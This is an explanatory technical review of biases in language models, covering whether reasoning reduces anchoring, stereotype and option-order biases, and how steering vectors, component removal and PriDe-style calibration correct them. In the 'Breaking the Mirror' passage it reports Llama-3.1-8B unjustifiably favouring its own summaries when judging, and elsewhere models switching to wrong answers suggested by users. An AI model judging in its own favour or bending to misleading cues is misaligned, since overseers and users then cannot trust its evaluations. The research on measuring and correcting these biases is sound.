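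Bias did not reliably decline with more reasoning in any model, and reasoning models were not less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher with reasoning (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Typical sizes were between 0.24 and 0.30, so any average benefit from reasoning on these scenarios is likely to be very small.

Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. Framing reliably went in the opposite direction, scoring −0.336. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but five scenarios per bias were too few to establish a general reversal. A vector designed to push a model away from typical human errors could make these reversed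 biases worse.

Instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering did a little better than longer reasoning. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it, but the average fall was only 0.015, about a tenth of the bias, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). The study was too small to settle whether the instruction reduces anchoring. With five scenarios, a test that counts only the direction of change can't give a p-value below .0625, even if all five change in the same direction.

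It also has limited bearing on small models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are proprietary, the DeepSeek models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the list of models doesn't include the sizes of the two Qwen3 models. A small model might be more susceptible to an anchor, or reason about it less well.

### Stereotypes

Pearman and colleagues tested three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the results for these models favour reasoning more than the study's overall conclusion does. Step-by-step prompting reduced the lean towards stereotyped answers in eight of the twelve combinations of model and test. On BBQ and SocioEconomicQA, the lean fell in all three models. On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, it fell in two cases and rose in four, but never by more than 0.05. The largest fall was from 0.645 to 0.338, in Qwen2.5-7B on SocioEconomicQA.

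Many of the unfavorable results came from QwQ, a larger reasoning model with about 32 billion parameters. Step-by-step reasoning increased its lean toward stereotypes on all four tests and doubled it on StereoSet, from 0.348 to 0.696. However, some of the larger models' scores are based on very few answers. Qwen2.5-32B chose "cannot be determined" on 99.9% of the BBQ questions, so its score of −1, the most extreme value against the stereotype, came from the few that remained.

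Pearman and colleagues took each direct answer from a single token, so the lean in those answers is evidence of an early bias. Their probes could not provide that evidence.

To find out when reasoning helps, they labelled 257 reasoning texts by hand and trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Logical coherence was about equally common before biased and unbiased answers. The only behaviour associated with the correct answer was noticing that the description didn't contain enough information. This corrects bias when "cannot be determined" is one of the options, but it is little evidence that reasoning would help in a task where the model has to choose someone.

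The researchers suspect that the models had partly memorised BBQ. Some reasoning texts repeated details word for word from a version of the question that was not in the prompt. Openly biased statements appeared only on SocioEconomicQA, the one test published after the models' training data ended. But memorisation can't fully explain the fall in the lean, because it fell in all three small models on that test too.

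*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models via Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Kaneko, Bollegala and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier and more optimistic result on a task with a checkable answer. Models counted the feminine or masculine words in a list that also included words linked to one gender only by stereotype. Step-by-step prompting reduced the bias. A model that goes through the list word by word has a definite rule to apply, much as it does on a factual question.

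Reasoning reduces bias on word association tests in some models but not others. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) covers 15 stereotypes. In one test, models were given a shuffled list of words about careers and families and had to attach a man's or a woman's name to each. A score of 1 means that every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 means balance. Across all the stereotypes, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.413, while o3, a reasoning model from the same company, averaged 0.130. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 0.589 to 0.181 with thinking switched on. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and Llama 3.3 70B, the only open model tested, stayed at 0.46 with a step-by-step prompt.

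The researchers then tested words without social content. "Cause", for example, has a neutral meaning but usually appears next to bad things, and models pick up the association. Reasoning did not reduce these associations as it had reduced the stereotypes, so even in GPT and Claude it doesn't seem to correct learned associations in general. A plausible explanation is that reasoning lets the models' training against social prejudice take effect. If so, a small open model with less of that training would benefit less. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that chain of thought did not significantly reduce implicit bias across ten models, and that the models' associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical scenarios.

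An association can also affect the reasoning while the answer stays correct. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Lee and Lai adapted a test in which people sort words into paired categories and are slower when the pairing contradicts a stereotype. They told models how to sort the words and counted the reasoning tokens. Models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens when the pairing went against the common association. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) interprets the tokens as effort. In an earlier version of Lee and Lai's paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when pairings about race and gender matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai linked this to safety training that makes the model more careful with sensitive material.

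Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, offer a possible explanation for the extra tokens. They argue that a reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it has processed the question, and reflects for too long when its reasoning conflicts with that guess. When they planted such a guess, the amount of redundant reasoning changed accordingly. None of the remedies they tried eliminated the first guess's influence.

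If they are right, an early bias can cause long reasoning, and long reasoning can also correct the bias. Comparing a model's short replies with its long ones is then weak evidence of whether reasoning corrects the bias, because the bias may have caused the difference in length. To test this, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves, and in the dose-response study that worked properly only for Claude.

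The table below compares the biases on the two tests. "Not tested" marks the combinations that none of these studies measured.

| Bias | Present before the first word in small models | Smaller after reasoning in small models | Smaller after reasoning in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order, one right answer | Yes, in one-letter answers | Partly: Li and colleagues still found gaps of about 5 points in English | Mostly, and nearly gone in DeepSeek's thinking mode |
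| Option order, no right answer | Yes, in one-letter answers | No: Buchanan and Foster found a larger bias in four models, reversed in one | Partly: Wang, Lou and colleagues found less in DeepSeek-R1 than in V3 |
| Hinted answer | Yes: Gupta and colleagues detected it at the last prompt token | Still present after reasoning; reduction not tested | Partly, and more on facts than on preferences |
| Gender stereotype in questions | Yes, in one-token answers | Often: Pearman and colleagues found a fall in 8 of 12 cases | Rarely, and worse in QwQ |
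| Stereotyped word associations | Not tested | Not tested | Apsel and Jones found a fall in GPT and Claude, but not in Gemini or Llama |
| Anchoring | Not tested | Not tested | No reliable decline in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* |
| Framing, loss aversion, escalation, availability, confirmation | Not tested | Not tested | No reliable decline, and mostly opposite to the human direction |

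## How a debiasing vector is built and applied

A user who can't rely on reasoning to remove a bias can try to subtract it with a steering vector. Building one usually requires only averaging the model's activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the prompts and later deciding how strongly to apply the vector.

### Choosing the prompts

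Gupta and colleagues contrasted two groups of prompts that both contained a hint or similar cue. The simplest contrast, between prompts with a hint and the same prompts without one, mostly reflects the presence of the hint, and a model can register a hint without following it. They kept only questions the model answered correctly without the cue, and dropped those where the cue favoured the right answer. The first group contained the prompts on which the model switched to the suggested letter, roughly 3,700 to 7,200 per model across seven kinds of bias. The second contained those on which it kept the right answer.

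Models might follow the cues more often on hard questions, in which case the vector would partly represent difficulty. To check this, the researchers removed the cues and ran the same questions through base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A probe could hardly distinguish the questions on which models had followed the cues from those on which they had not. Its average AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54 depending on the bias, where 0.5 is chance, which suggests that difficulty contributes little.

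The user with the customer complaints could do something similar with complaints whose category they already know. For each complaint, they would write prompts listing the four categories in several orders, and keep the prompts where the right category is not under A. The prompts on which the model wrongly picked A would form the biased group, and those on which it picked the right category would form the neutral group.

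Here, every prompt in the biased group leads to the answer A, and no prompt in the neutral group does. The resulting vector will partly represent "the answer is A", so subtracting it will push the model away from A even when A is right. The vector that Tang and colleagues built from A and B questions has the same problem. With hints, a leaning towards any one letter mostly averages out because the hinted letter varies.

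A few hundred prompts are often enough. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used 128 prompts per group to build each vector, a number they describe as standard, and another 32 per group to choose between candidate vectors.

### Recording and subtracting

The vector is then the difference between the two groups' average activations, as described earlier:

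v = (average of h over biased prompts) − (average of h over neutral prompts)

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls this difference in means the standard method and averages activations over the tokens of the model's answer. For a bias that is present before the answer, the natural choice is to use activations from a token at the end of the prompt.

The end of the prompt could mean any of several tokens, because instruct models wrap the user's text in a chat template, a set of extra tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The number of these tokens differs between models, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the best token to record from can differ too. Cheng and colleagues got their best vector from the last token in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth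 from last in Qwen3-8B.

The subtraction gives one vector per layer. Researchers often divide v by its length to get a direction d of length 1. Gupta and colleagues did this for each of four datasets and averaged the results, so every dataset counted equally.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying each candidate on questions not used to build the vector. In Gupta and colleagues' five instruct models, the direction separated the two groups best between 55% and 74% of the way through the layers, or about layers 18 to 24 in a 32-layer model.

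It is less clear whether to use one layer's direction or a separate direction for every layer. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, compared the two in classifiers, which are simpler models that assign images or sentences to categories. On a test of recognising gender in photographs, with age as the source of bias, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group was 74% without any intervention, 77–80% with the direction from the best single layer, and 47–51% with a separate direction for every layer. On a test of recognising birds against misleading backgrounds, the separate directions did better. These mixed results are a good reason to test both options, although the classifiers were not generative models.

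Gupta and colleagues (the team that studied hints) tried seven strengths from 0.1 to 8. For each model, they chose the one that corrected the most spoiled answers while keeping at least 90% of correct answers correct. This was 0.1 for Llama and Mistral, 0.25 for OLMo, 4 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. A strength that suits one model may therefore be many times too large or too small for another.

The 90% limit mattered a great deal in Llama, where a strength of 0.1 corrected 7.4% of the spoiled answers. In a related test without the limit, a strength of 0.5 corrected 29.2%. A vector can therefore remove more bias if the user accepts more damage, but at high strengths that damage can extend well beyond the spoiled answers.

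A larger α doesn't always produce more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model on four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt set out to find such a vector, so the result doesn't show that ordinary debiasing vectors behave this way. But it does mean that testing a vector at one strength doesn't establish that it will do the same thing at another.

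After tuning, the user needs a new set of prompts for the final measurement. If they try 30 layers and seven strengths on the same 32 prompts, the best of the 210 combinations will look better than it is.

### Other ways to find the direction

A steering vector can also come from a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. Tang and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish questions whose right answer was labelled A from those whose right answer was labelled B, and tried its weights as a steering vector alongside the difference in means.

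If the probe's training data has been rescaled so that every number varies by the same amount, the weights need converting before anyone can add them to a real activation. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) gives the conversion, shown here without the minus sign that turns it into a push away from the unwanted behaviour:

d = (w/σ) / |w/σ|

Here w is the list of weights, σ is the list of standard deviations of the original numbers, the division w/σ is done entry by entry, and the vertical bars mean length.

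The two methods can give different directions. The difference in means contains everything that differs between the groups on average. A probe is trained to find the combination of numbers that best separates them, so it may put heavy weight on a small but very consistent difference, even one the model never uses. Prompt layout also mattered in the study of agent failures. The vector, which was meant to stop a model from inventing web page elements, had a different effect in the original format than in another one at every strength.

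Some methods need no labelled examples. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, started with a few words related to the desired behaviour and worked backwards to a vector that makes the model more likely to produce such words. In Qwen3-1.7B this worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but was brittle for behaviours that a few words can't capture. A preference for the first option is probably one of those behaviours.

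Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used vectors the model already contains. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by looking at the text that activates them, and found that these neurons' vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. A person or another model still has to find a neuron that matches the bias, and there may not be one.

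A final option is to train the vector directly, by rewarding the model for correct answers and adjusting only v. This takes the most computation and requires a way to check the answers.

### Four ways to intervene

There are several ways to use this direction. In the formulas below, v is the difference in means and d is v scaled to length 1. The product d·h, called the component of the activation h along d, measures how far h extends in that direction.

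The first intervention is the constant addition already described, with a negative α to move away from the bias:

h′ = h + αv

The second removes the component along the direction altogether:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

The third sets the component to a neutral value c, usually its average over the neutral prompts:

h′ = h + (c − d·h)d

The fourth acts only when a detector g, such as a probe, gives a score above a threshold t:

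h′ = h + αv if g(h) > t, and h′ = h otherwise

A small example with two numbers per activation shows how they differ. Suppose the biased prompts have an average activation of (3, 1) and the neutral ones an average of (1, 1). The difference is v = (2, 0), so d = (1, 0), and the component along d is the first number, whose neutral value is 1. Suppose also that a new biased prompt has the activation (2.5, 4) and a new unbiased prompt has the activation (1, 2).

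| Intervention | Biased prompt | Unbiased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Add αv with α = −1 | (0.5, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| Remove the component | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Set the component to 1 | (1, 4) | (1, 2) |

Constant addition moves both activations by the same amount. The biased prompt ends up at 0.5, slightly below the neutral value of 1. The unbiased prompt, which was already at 1, moves to −1, as far below neutral as the average biased prompt was above it. Reducing the strength to α = −0.75 moves the biased prompt to exactly 1, but it still moves the unbiased one to −0.5.

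Removing the component sets it to zero, but the neutral value here is 1, so both prompts end up one unit too low. Setting the component to 1 corrects the biased prompt and leaves the unbiased one unchanged. A detector with its threshold at 2 would also leave the unbiased prompt unchanged, but it would move the biased one to 0.5.

Overshooting also occurs in real models. When Gupta and colleagues applied their vectors to questions without a cue, the models kept 94–98% of their correct answers, compared with 99% for random vectors. The loss is small, but it affects users whose prompts needed no correction. The researchers suggest adding a detector as a next step. FairSteer, a method for reducing stereotypes, already uses one. K-CAST, a method for reducing reasoning errors, compares each prompt with stored examples and adjusts its steering accordingly.

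The third intervention looks best in the example because the bias affects only one of the two prompts and the direction carries no other information. If a model adds the same bonus to option A on every prompt, both activations contain the bias, and subtracting a constant is the right correction. Setting the component to a fixed value would then be worse. It would give every prompt the same value along a direction that partly represents "the answer is A", and so erase some of the evidence for A where A is correct. Constant addition keeps the differences between prompts. In the table, the two first numbers are 1.5 apart both before and after it, whereas the second and third interventions make them equal.

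The user also has to decide where in the text to intervene. Gupta and colleagues changed only the last token before a one-letter answer, though at every layer. Cheng and colleagues changed every token in both the prompt and the reply. People who remove a component often do so at every layer, because otherwise a later layer can add it back.

A vector built from one-letter answers may not be suitable when the model reasons before answering. In a pilot experiment with reasoning, Gupta and colleagues found that the direction for the same bias was much weaker and largely different.

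### What the vector does in later layers

A steering vector added at a middle layer still passes through the remaining layers. In each of these, the attention block computes scores that determine how much each token draws on every earlier token, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the scores. The vector could change the scores or the information that is copied.

Cheng and colleagues measured separately how much steering depends on attention scores and on the information that attention copies. They tested vectors that make models refuse or accept requests in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. Holding all the attention scores at their unsteered values weakened the steering by an average of only 8.8%, while freezing the copied information weakened it by 64%. The feed-forward blocks also mattered, since removing the vector from their input weakened the steering by 45%.

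The arithmetic of attention helps to explain the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, each attention head takes a weighted average of the activations hⱼ, with weights aⱼ that add up to 1, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix M. If steering adds αv to every token, the head's output becomes

Σⱼ aⱼ M(hⱼ + αv) = Σⱼ aⱼ M hⱼ + αMv

The extra term αMv is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. Each head therefore turns one constant vector into another and passes it on. When the researchers translated these new vectors into words, several corresponded to ideas such as "forbidding", even when the original vector did not translate into anything readable.

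They also compared the difference in means with two kinds of trained vector in the two smaller models. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), but they worked through nearly the same connections, with an overlap of around 90% or more. How a vector is found may therefore matter less than expected for this kind of steering.

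Nobody has run this analysis on a debiasing vector, and Cheng and colleagues caution that some of their findings may be specific to refusal. If the findings do carry over, and a model favours the first option because it attends to it too much, a steering vector would probably leave that attention unchanged and offset its effect later in the model. ATLAS, described earlier, instead scales down the attention itself.

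In the last layer, the vector has a much simpler effect. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector for one layer at a time by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully retrained one. Nearly all it did was make the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the same gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the gain was smaller, the vector made the model more likely to begin with "Step".

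A last-layer debiasing vector for option A would probably work the same way, as a fixed penalty on the token "A". That may be what the user wants, but lowering the score of "A" directly would be simpler. The vector also stays active after the first token, which Sinii and colleagues suggest is why adding the word "Step" to the prompt sometimes worked better than the vector in Llama. In a longer reply, a penalty on "A" could likewise affect sentences that begin with that word.

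Vectors added one layer earlier improved the results further, mostly through the feed-forward block, which agrees with the finding that attention patterns matter little. But the shift does not stay perfectly constant as it passes through the layers. One layer after the vector was added in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each token's shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. Further on, it fell for some layers, though never below 0.3.

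### What "without retraining" means

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and removing the vector restores the original model exactly, but the method still requires data and tuning. The difference in means requires examples sorted into two groups, and sorting them usually requires the right answers. Choosing the layer and the strength requires more labelled examples, and all of this has to be repeated for each new model. Training a vector by reward is ordinary optimisation, but it adjusts far fewer numbers than retraining the model would.

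The line between steering and editing the weights is also thinner than it looks. Many networks have layers that compute

y = Wz + b

where z is the input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant called a bias term. (The name has nothing to do with bias in the model's answers.) Adding αv to the output gives Wz + (b + αv), so anyone who replaces b with b + αv gets the same result with no extra step at run time. This is why the work on training one vector per layer has the title *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*.

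Removing a component can go into the weights too, even without a bias term. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give the formula

W′ = W − ddᵀW

where dᵀ is d written as a row. Applied to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, this stops the model from ever writing anything along d. The third intervention combines this kind of edit with a constant. *WAQS* (2026) shows more generally that steering made up of a linear part and a constant can be folded into a model's weights, even though its effect depends on the input.

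Many recent models have no bias terms, and Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset therefore can't be absorbed into the weights. This is correct as exact algebra, because a matrix always maps a zero input to a zero output. But in *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found a practical workaround while working on a different problem.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model without bias terms in its linear layers, tends to repeat itself until it reaches the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 maths problems and got 15.4% right. Syed retrained a tiny fraction of the weights, choosing those with the most influence on the training objective. In an edit of 1,398 weights, 64% multiply just four numbers inside the first three layers, and those numbers hardly change from token to token. The steadiest had an average of −2.69 and a standard deviation of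 0.07. Adding Δ to the weights that multiply this number makes the layer add roughly −2.69Δ to every token, so the change acts as the missing bias term.

To test this, Syed trained only the weights attached to those four numbers, calculated the three constant vectors that should be equivalent to the edit, and added them to the original model. On 96 problems, the model with the vectors got 45.8% right, the edited model 42.7%, and the original 11.5%. The first two agreed on the most probable next token 98.1% of the time, but the edited model finished 69 of its answers and the model with the vectors only 57. Syed didn't test whether the rest of the larger edit also acts as a constant. The experiment covered only repetitive reasoning in one model, but the algebra isn't specific to that behaviour, so a debiasing vector could be stored in the same way.

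A better-known edit of the same model works differently. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's maths without a training loop. The edit raised the model's score on the MATH-500 test from 7.9% to 48.1%, and they presented the method as a new way of programming networks. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation.

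*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) closely follows the procedure above. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one repetitive and one productive in each pair, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text. It then subtracted a multiple of that direction from the weights in two layers. Subtracting it once, which removes the component, raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Subtracting it three times, which reverses the component and doubles it, raised accuracy to 48%. Using a random direction instead gave 12.5%.

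Pushing past zero helped here because the aim was to get the model out of a loop, and overshooting did little harm. A debiasing vector is meant to leave the model with no preference either way, so overshooting would replace a bias toward option A with a bias against it.

Of the four interventions, the one with a detector is the hardest to store, because a threshold is neither a constant nor a linear map. An extra neuron might store it, since Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts. Otherwise, the user has to run the detector alongside the model.

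## Steering against answer-order and hint biases

SteerFair, a method that Adila and colleagues published in 2024, finds directions for option order without using the right answers, because a preference for a position can be imitated without them. For a question with two options, they wrote out both orders and answered each with the first option. The right answer comes first in only one order, so the resulting texts share the position of the chosen option but not its correctness. They then did the same for the last option.

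They ran a model on these texts and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. (An attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel.) For each head and each rule, they took the first principal component, the direction along which the recorded outputs vary most. They made each head's directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them. When the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of this average from the head's output, then rescaled the output to its original length.

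It's unclear whether this finds the right direction, because the first principal component, as usually computed, shows how the texts in a group differ, while the rule is what they share. The support for SteerFair therefore comes from its results.

Adila and colleagues tested SteerFair on three vision-language models, which answer questions about images: LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with 13 billion parameters each, and IDEFICS, with 9 billion. Compared with no steering, SteerFair lowered the standard deviation of accuracy across answer orders by an average of 9.3 points on the two tests that report accuracy. Average accuracy changed little, by between −1.1 and +1.2 points. The abstract also gives an average accuracy gain of 10.86 points over a supervised method, but the introduction gives the same number as a reduction in variability. The detailed results support only a version of the introduction's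 claim, in which the standard deviation was 10.86 points lower, to within rounding, than with inference-time intervention, a steering method that had used 100 labelled questions.

The effect varied widely around the averages. On multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation for IDEFICS fell only from 18.1 points to 15.2. The largest drop was for InstructBLIP, from 24.2 points to 0.6, on a test of whether a caption fits a picture. But half of those captions fit, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50% in either order. InstructBLIP scored 51.4% without steering and 50.3% with it, so steering made it more consistent but left its accuracy near chance.

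SteerFair also worked less well on questions with more options, perhaps because it averages one direction per option. Directions found on one dataset sometimes worked on another. In LLaVA, a direction from another dataset cut the standard deviation on the caption test from 12.6 points to 1.5, more than the direction from the caption test itself did. But in InstructBLIP, using a direction from another dataset lowered the average score on the MME test from 1,176 to 844 and made the results less stable.

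### Hints and other misleading cues

The most thorough trial in small text models is the one by Gupta and colleagues, whose way of building vectors the previous section described. It covers seven biases, each of which pulls the model towards a particular wrong letter:

- the user suggests an answer
- the conversation contains an earlier answer that the model supposedly gave
- the prompt includes a true but irrelevant fact
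- the prompt includes an irrelevant argument
- the worked examples have wrong answers
- the word "squares" at the end of a worked example's question goes with a particular letter
- the worked examples judge decisions by how they turned out

A planted earlier answer swayed both models more often than a user's suggestion did. Among questions where the model either kept its right answer or switched to the one the cue suggested, Qwen2.5-7B switched in 28% of cases with a planted answer and 13% with a user's suggestion. OLMo-2-7B switched in about 99% of cases with a planted answer and 43% with a user's suggestion.

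To check that a direction wasn't specific to one set of questions, Gupta and colleagues built it from three datasets and tested it on a fourth. Six of the biases had enough datasets for this, which gave 116 tests across the five models. In every test, the direction was better than random directions at separating answers the cue had spoiled from those that had withstood it. The average AUROC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.69 in Mistral to 0.82 in Qwen. User suggestions were among the easiest cues to detect, and misleading worked examples were among the hardest.

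In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal was strongest at layer 17 of 32. This agrees with the logit-lens experiment on the same model, in which the user's opinion began to change the likely answer at about layer 16.

Some letters occurred more often than others among the spoiled answers, so a direction might still represent a letter rather than a tendency to follow cues. When the researchers balanced the letters and rebuilt the directions, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.041 in any model, and no change was statistically significant. The directions therefore seem to capture mainly whether the model follows the cue.

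The bias was easier to detect than to remove. Gupta and colleagues measured removal by the recovery rate, the share of answers made wrong by the cue that became correct when they subtracted the direction. They also counted how many answers that had stayed correct despite the cue became wrong. The figures for random directions in this table are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Model | Spoiled answers recovered | Recovered with a random direction | Right answers lost |
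|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Between 80% and 93% of the spoiled answers stayed wrong. In some models, the percentage of right answers lost understates the harm, because it applies to a much larger group. In Qwen, about three times as many answers withstood the cue as were spoiled by it, so the losses cancel most of the gain. After weighting the rates by group size, the net gain on prompts with a misleading cue is roughly 1 percentage point in Qwen, 2 in Llama and Mistral, 3 in Gemma and 6 in OLMo.

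The same vectors also made the models lose 2–6% of their right answers on prompts without a cue, so steering every prompt would lower overall accuracy unless a large share of the prompts contained a misleading cue. This calculation leaves out correct hints, which Gupta and colleagues excluded from the experiment. A vector that makes a model less willing to follow hints could lower accuracy further on prompts that contain them.

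One vector can't correct all of these biases equally well. At a higher strength in Llama, a direction built for a different bias recovered 21.9% of the spoiled answers on average, compared with 29.2% for the bias's own direction and 0.8% for a random one. Even similar cues can have different directions. The directions for a user's suggestion and for a planted earlier answer pointed partly opposite ways in Llama, with a cosine similarity of −0.25, while in Gemma the similarity was 0.40. A vector built for one kind of hint therefore needs to be tested separately on any other kind.

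The models seem to acquire most of this susceptibility after pre-training. In four of the five families, the base model switched to the suggested answer on at most 4 questions for every 100 on which the instruct model switched. In the fifth, Qwen, the base model switched more often than the instruct model. In OLMo's published training checkpoints, before supervised fine-tuning, misleading cues spoiled 5.3% of the answers the model otherwise got right. After fine-tuning, they spoiled 57.7%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers should address these biases in training as well as when the model runs.

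Their trial leaves out option order because the benchmark they used tests it by having a model judge two replies rather than pick a letter. Tang and colleagues used a vector to move answers from A to B, but their model was writing questions rather than answering them. For text models that answer multiple-choice questions, the evidence on steering against option order is therefore much thinner than the evidence on hints.

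### Models that judge answers

Option order also affects reward models, which developers use to score replies when training other models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and build on Qwen or Llama models, and the fifth builds on an older model, DeBERTa. The researchers moved the right answer from A to D and checked whether the reward model still scored it highest. They report deviations between positions of 2–28%, with the highest from the DeBERTa model on maths questions. The newer models reached 17%.

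To reduce the bias, the researchers found directions that represent the selected answer being at position A, B, C or D. They removed the activation's component along all of these directions just before the model computed its score. This suits a reward model, which only has to output a number, better than a model that answers questions, because a model needs some representation of the letter "A" to write it.

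The correction significantly reduced the position effect in three of the five models. In the detailed results these are DeBERTa, Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B, but the accompanying text lists the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model instead of Skywork-Qwen-8B. On maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 in DeBERTa, but only from 7.8 to 6.4 in Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 10.8 to 7.9 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B it stayed at about 7.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

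Hints were harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24–63% of cases, even though they had picked the right answer without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other damage. Fein and colleagues therefore treat position bias as reducible with a linear correction, but agreement with users as hard to reduce this way. Gupta and colleagues had partial success with hints in instruct models, but they tested only wrong hints, so their result doesn't contradict this.

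A model that judges texts may also favour its own. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B choose between its own summary of a news article and one by GPT-3.5. They ran each pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the choice changed with the order. Three other models then voted on which summary was better, to separate unjustified self-preference from cases where Llama's summary deserved to be chosen.

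A difference-in-means vector changed 97% of the unjustified choices, but it also changed 87–93% of the justified ones and 20–23% of the choices in which Llama had correctly picked GPT-3.5's summary. The vector mostly makes Llama reject its own summaries, whether they are good or bad. Retraining Llama on pairs of preferred and rejected answers corrected only 49% of the unjustified choices, but changed just 11% of the justified ones and 8% of the choices for GPT-3.5. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that steering substantially outperforms retraining, but this is true only if one ignores the correct judgements that steering reverses.

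In an earlier version of the experiment, the same team changed only about 26% of Llama's biased judgements by subtracting a vector at layer 12. That version had no outside judges, so some of those judgements may have been justified. The vector was much better at strengthening the bias than removing it. Adding it made Llama switch to its own summary in about 85% of the pairs where it had chosen GPT-3.5's.

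### Reordering and calibration

Two fixes for option-order bias take less work than steering and don't change the activations. The simpler one averages answers over reordered options, and it doesn't require all 24 orders of a four-option question. Four runs are enough if the options rotate so that each appears once under every letter. The user then averages the probabilities by content rather than by letter.

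The other fix measures the model's preference for each letter and removes it from the scores. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced a version called PriDe. It rotates the options on a small sample of questions, typically 5%, and computes

preference(A) ∝ exp(average of log P(A) over the rotations)

and likewise for the other letters. Each option spends one rotation under A, so its content affects every letter's average equally and cancels out. This is why PriDe doesn't need the right answers. It averages the preferences over the sample, then corrects each remaining question after a single run:

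corrected P(option under A) ∝ P(A) / preference(A)

For example, suppose a model must choose whether a complaint concerns billing or delivery. When billing is option A, the model gives A a probability of 80%. When delivery is option A, it still gives A 60%, so its answer depends on the order. The odds of A are 4 in the first order and 1.5 in the second. Their geometric mean, about 2.45, is the model's preference for A over B. Dividing the odds of A by this number in each order leaves odds of 1.63 for billing in both, or a probability of 62%.

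Dividing probabilities by a fixed preference is the same as subtracting a fixed amount from the logits. PriDe is therefore close to a last-layer steering vector that penalises the letter A, except that it needs no search for a layer or a strength. For 1,000 complaints with four possible categories, PriDe would take about 1,150 runs, compared with 4,000 for rotating the answer options for every complaint.

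In tests on 20 models, the preference transferred reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. But it can change with the prompt. One Llama model avoided C with no worked examples and favoured it with five, so the user should measure the preference again after changing the prompt. Calibration also requires the probability of each letter. Anyone who runs an open model can get these probabilities, but commercial services rarely provide them (*GYROval*, 2026), and reordering is the only option when they don't.

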